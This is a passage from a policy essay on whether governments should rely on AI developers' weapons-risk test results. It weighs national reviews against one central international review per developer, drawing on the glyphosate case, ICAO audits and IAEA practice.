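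The rule covers conduct, so Estmark would not become responsible for how Orrin runs its tests merely by repeating a score. Estmark's published statement is its own act, but a wrong statement would break international law only if Estmark had a duty to report accurately, and no agreement in force appears to create such a duty for AI assessments.

A signed warning could have more serious consequences than a signed reassurance. The Biological Weapons Convention obliges its members to prevent anyone on their territory from developing biological weapons. A government that had said a model could help novices make such weapons would struggle to claim later that it had not known. It would therefore have a reason to act on the warning, though cautious lawyers might want to remove the warning before publication.

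The political effect may be larger than the legal one and can be harmful. Once Estmark repeats Orrin's result, Orrin can advertise that a government accepts it, and a second ministry may then cite Estmark as confirmation. Something similar happened with glyphosate, when a German ministry credited its own experts with judgements that came from the pesticide companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence. A government's endorsement of a claim is not a substitute for that evidence either.

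Estmark can limit the damage by stating exactly how much of a claim it accepts. If it writes "Orrin 3 does not help novices," it endorses the whole claim. It could instead write "Orrin reports that its model does not help novices, and we have not tested this," which confirms only that Orrin made the claim and would be much less useful to a company in an advertisement.

### Would one review per developer be better?

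An international team could review each developer's tests once, so that reviewers don't have to examine the same company's results in every national report. National reports would cite that review and otherwise cover domestic threats, access to materials, local safeguards and emergency response. METR's pilot study of four developers is a small precedent, although it was not about weapons and no group of states ran it.

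A central review could save considerable work. If thirty countries each discuss models from the same four developers, reviewers have to check 120 sets of claims about largely the same tests. A central team would write four reviews, leaving thirty shorter national reports to check. Reviewers could avoid much of the repeated work within the existing proposal by checking each distinct result once, however many states cite it. But a central review would also let every state cite the same document, with the same model version and date, and the team could notify all of them if it corrected a score.

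#### Why the home state would still matter

A central team would need access to closed models, which the developers' home states could withdraw. Another order like the American one of June 2026 would shut out most of an international team, because most of its members would be foreign nationals.

Home states also reasonably fear leaks. Trager and colleagues think that if an international body inspected the most advanced companies, the companies' technical secrets would probably spread, because inspectors would need to see how they build their systems. They therefore propose that a new International AI Organization certify states and leave each state to regulate its own companies. The organization could monitor a company directly only if the state with jurisdiction over it asked.

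That would help a small country that has AI companies but no regulator able to examine them. It would help Estmark much less, because Estmark is worried about another country's company. The states with the most advanced developers would probably keep the work for themselves, and other states would again have to rely on them.

Other proposals try to give home states a reason to cooperate. Under the plan by Trager and colleagues, states could refuse to import products that use AI from uncertified countries. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes an international agency to monitor national rules, backed by an agreement that states without certified rules could not import advanced chips. The threat of refused imports might persuade the United States to cooperate if enough large markets joined. The chip rule would probably have less effect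 there, because US companies design many of the chips.

#### One mistake could mislead everyone

If thirty governments cited one central review, they would all share its mistakes. A single team would also be an obvious target for lobbyists and spies. Aviation keeps some duplication for similar reasons. ICAO audits how well states oversee aviation and publishes the results, but the United States also runs its own assessments of other countries' oversight. A central AI review would also need a second team to check any result that could change many countries' conclusions.

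Central review could also weaken national responsibility. After an attack, a minister could say that the assessment was somebody else's, as the BfR's president said of the glyphosate report. Governments might stop employing people who understand model tests, and would then struggle to write even the national part. Without some idea of what help a violent group could get, Estmark can't judge whether the group could make a weapon.

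A central review of each developer still seems better than thirty governments reading the same model report separately, provided that each government must state which findings it accepts and how they apply in its own country. The review should add to each government's own diligence, and each government should keep its duty to ask questions.

The secrecy problem has a partial precedent. After inspectors discovered Iraq's hidden nuclear sites, the IAEA began to consider intelligence from its members. According to Trager and colleagues, it restricted the material to a few staff, made them sign confidentiality agreements and let states brief the director general privately. It also kept the ability to judge for itself whether the information was true. Home states could share weapons-test results with a central AI team on similar terms, although they would probably still withhold some. The team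 could start by testing open-weight models, which wouldn't require any developer's permission, and add closed ones as companies and their governments agreed.
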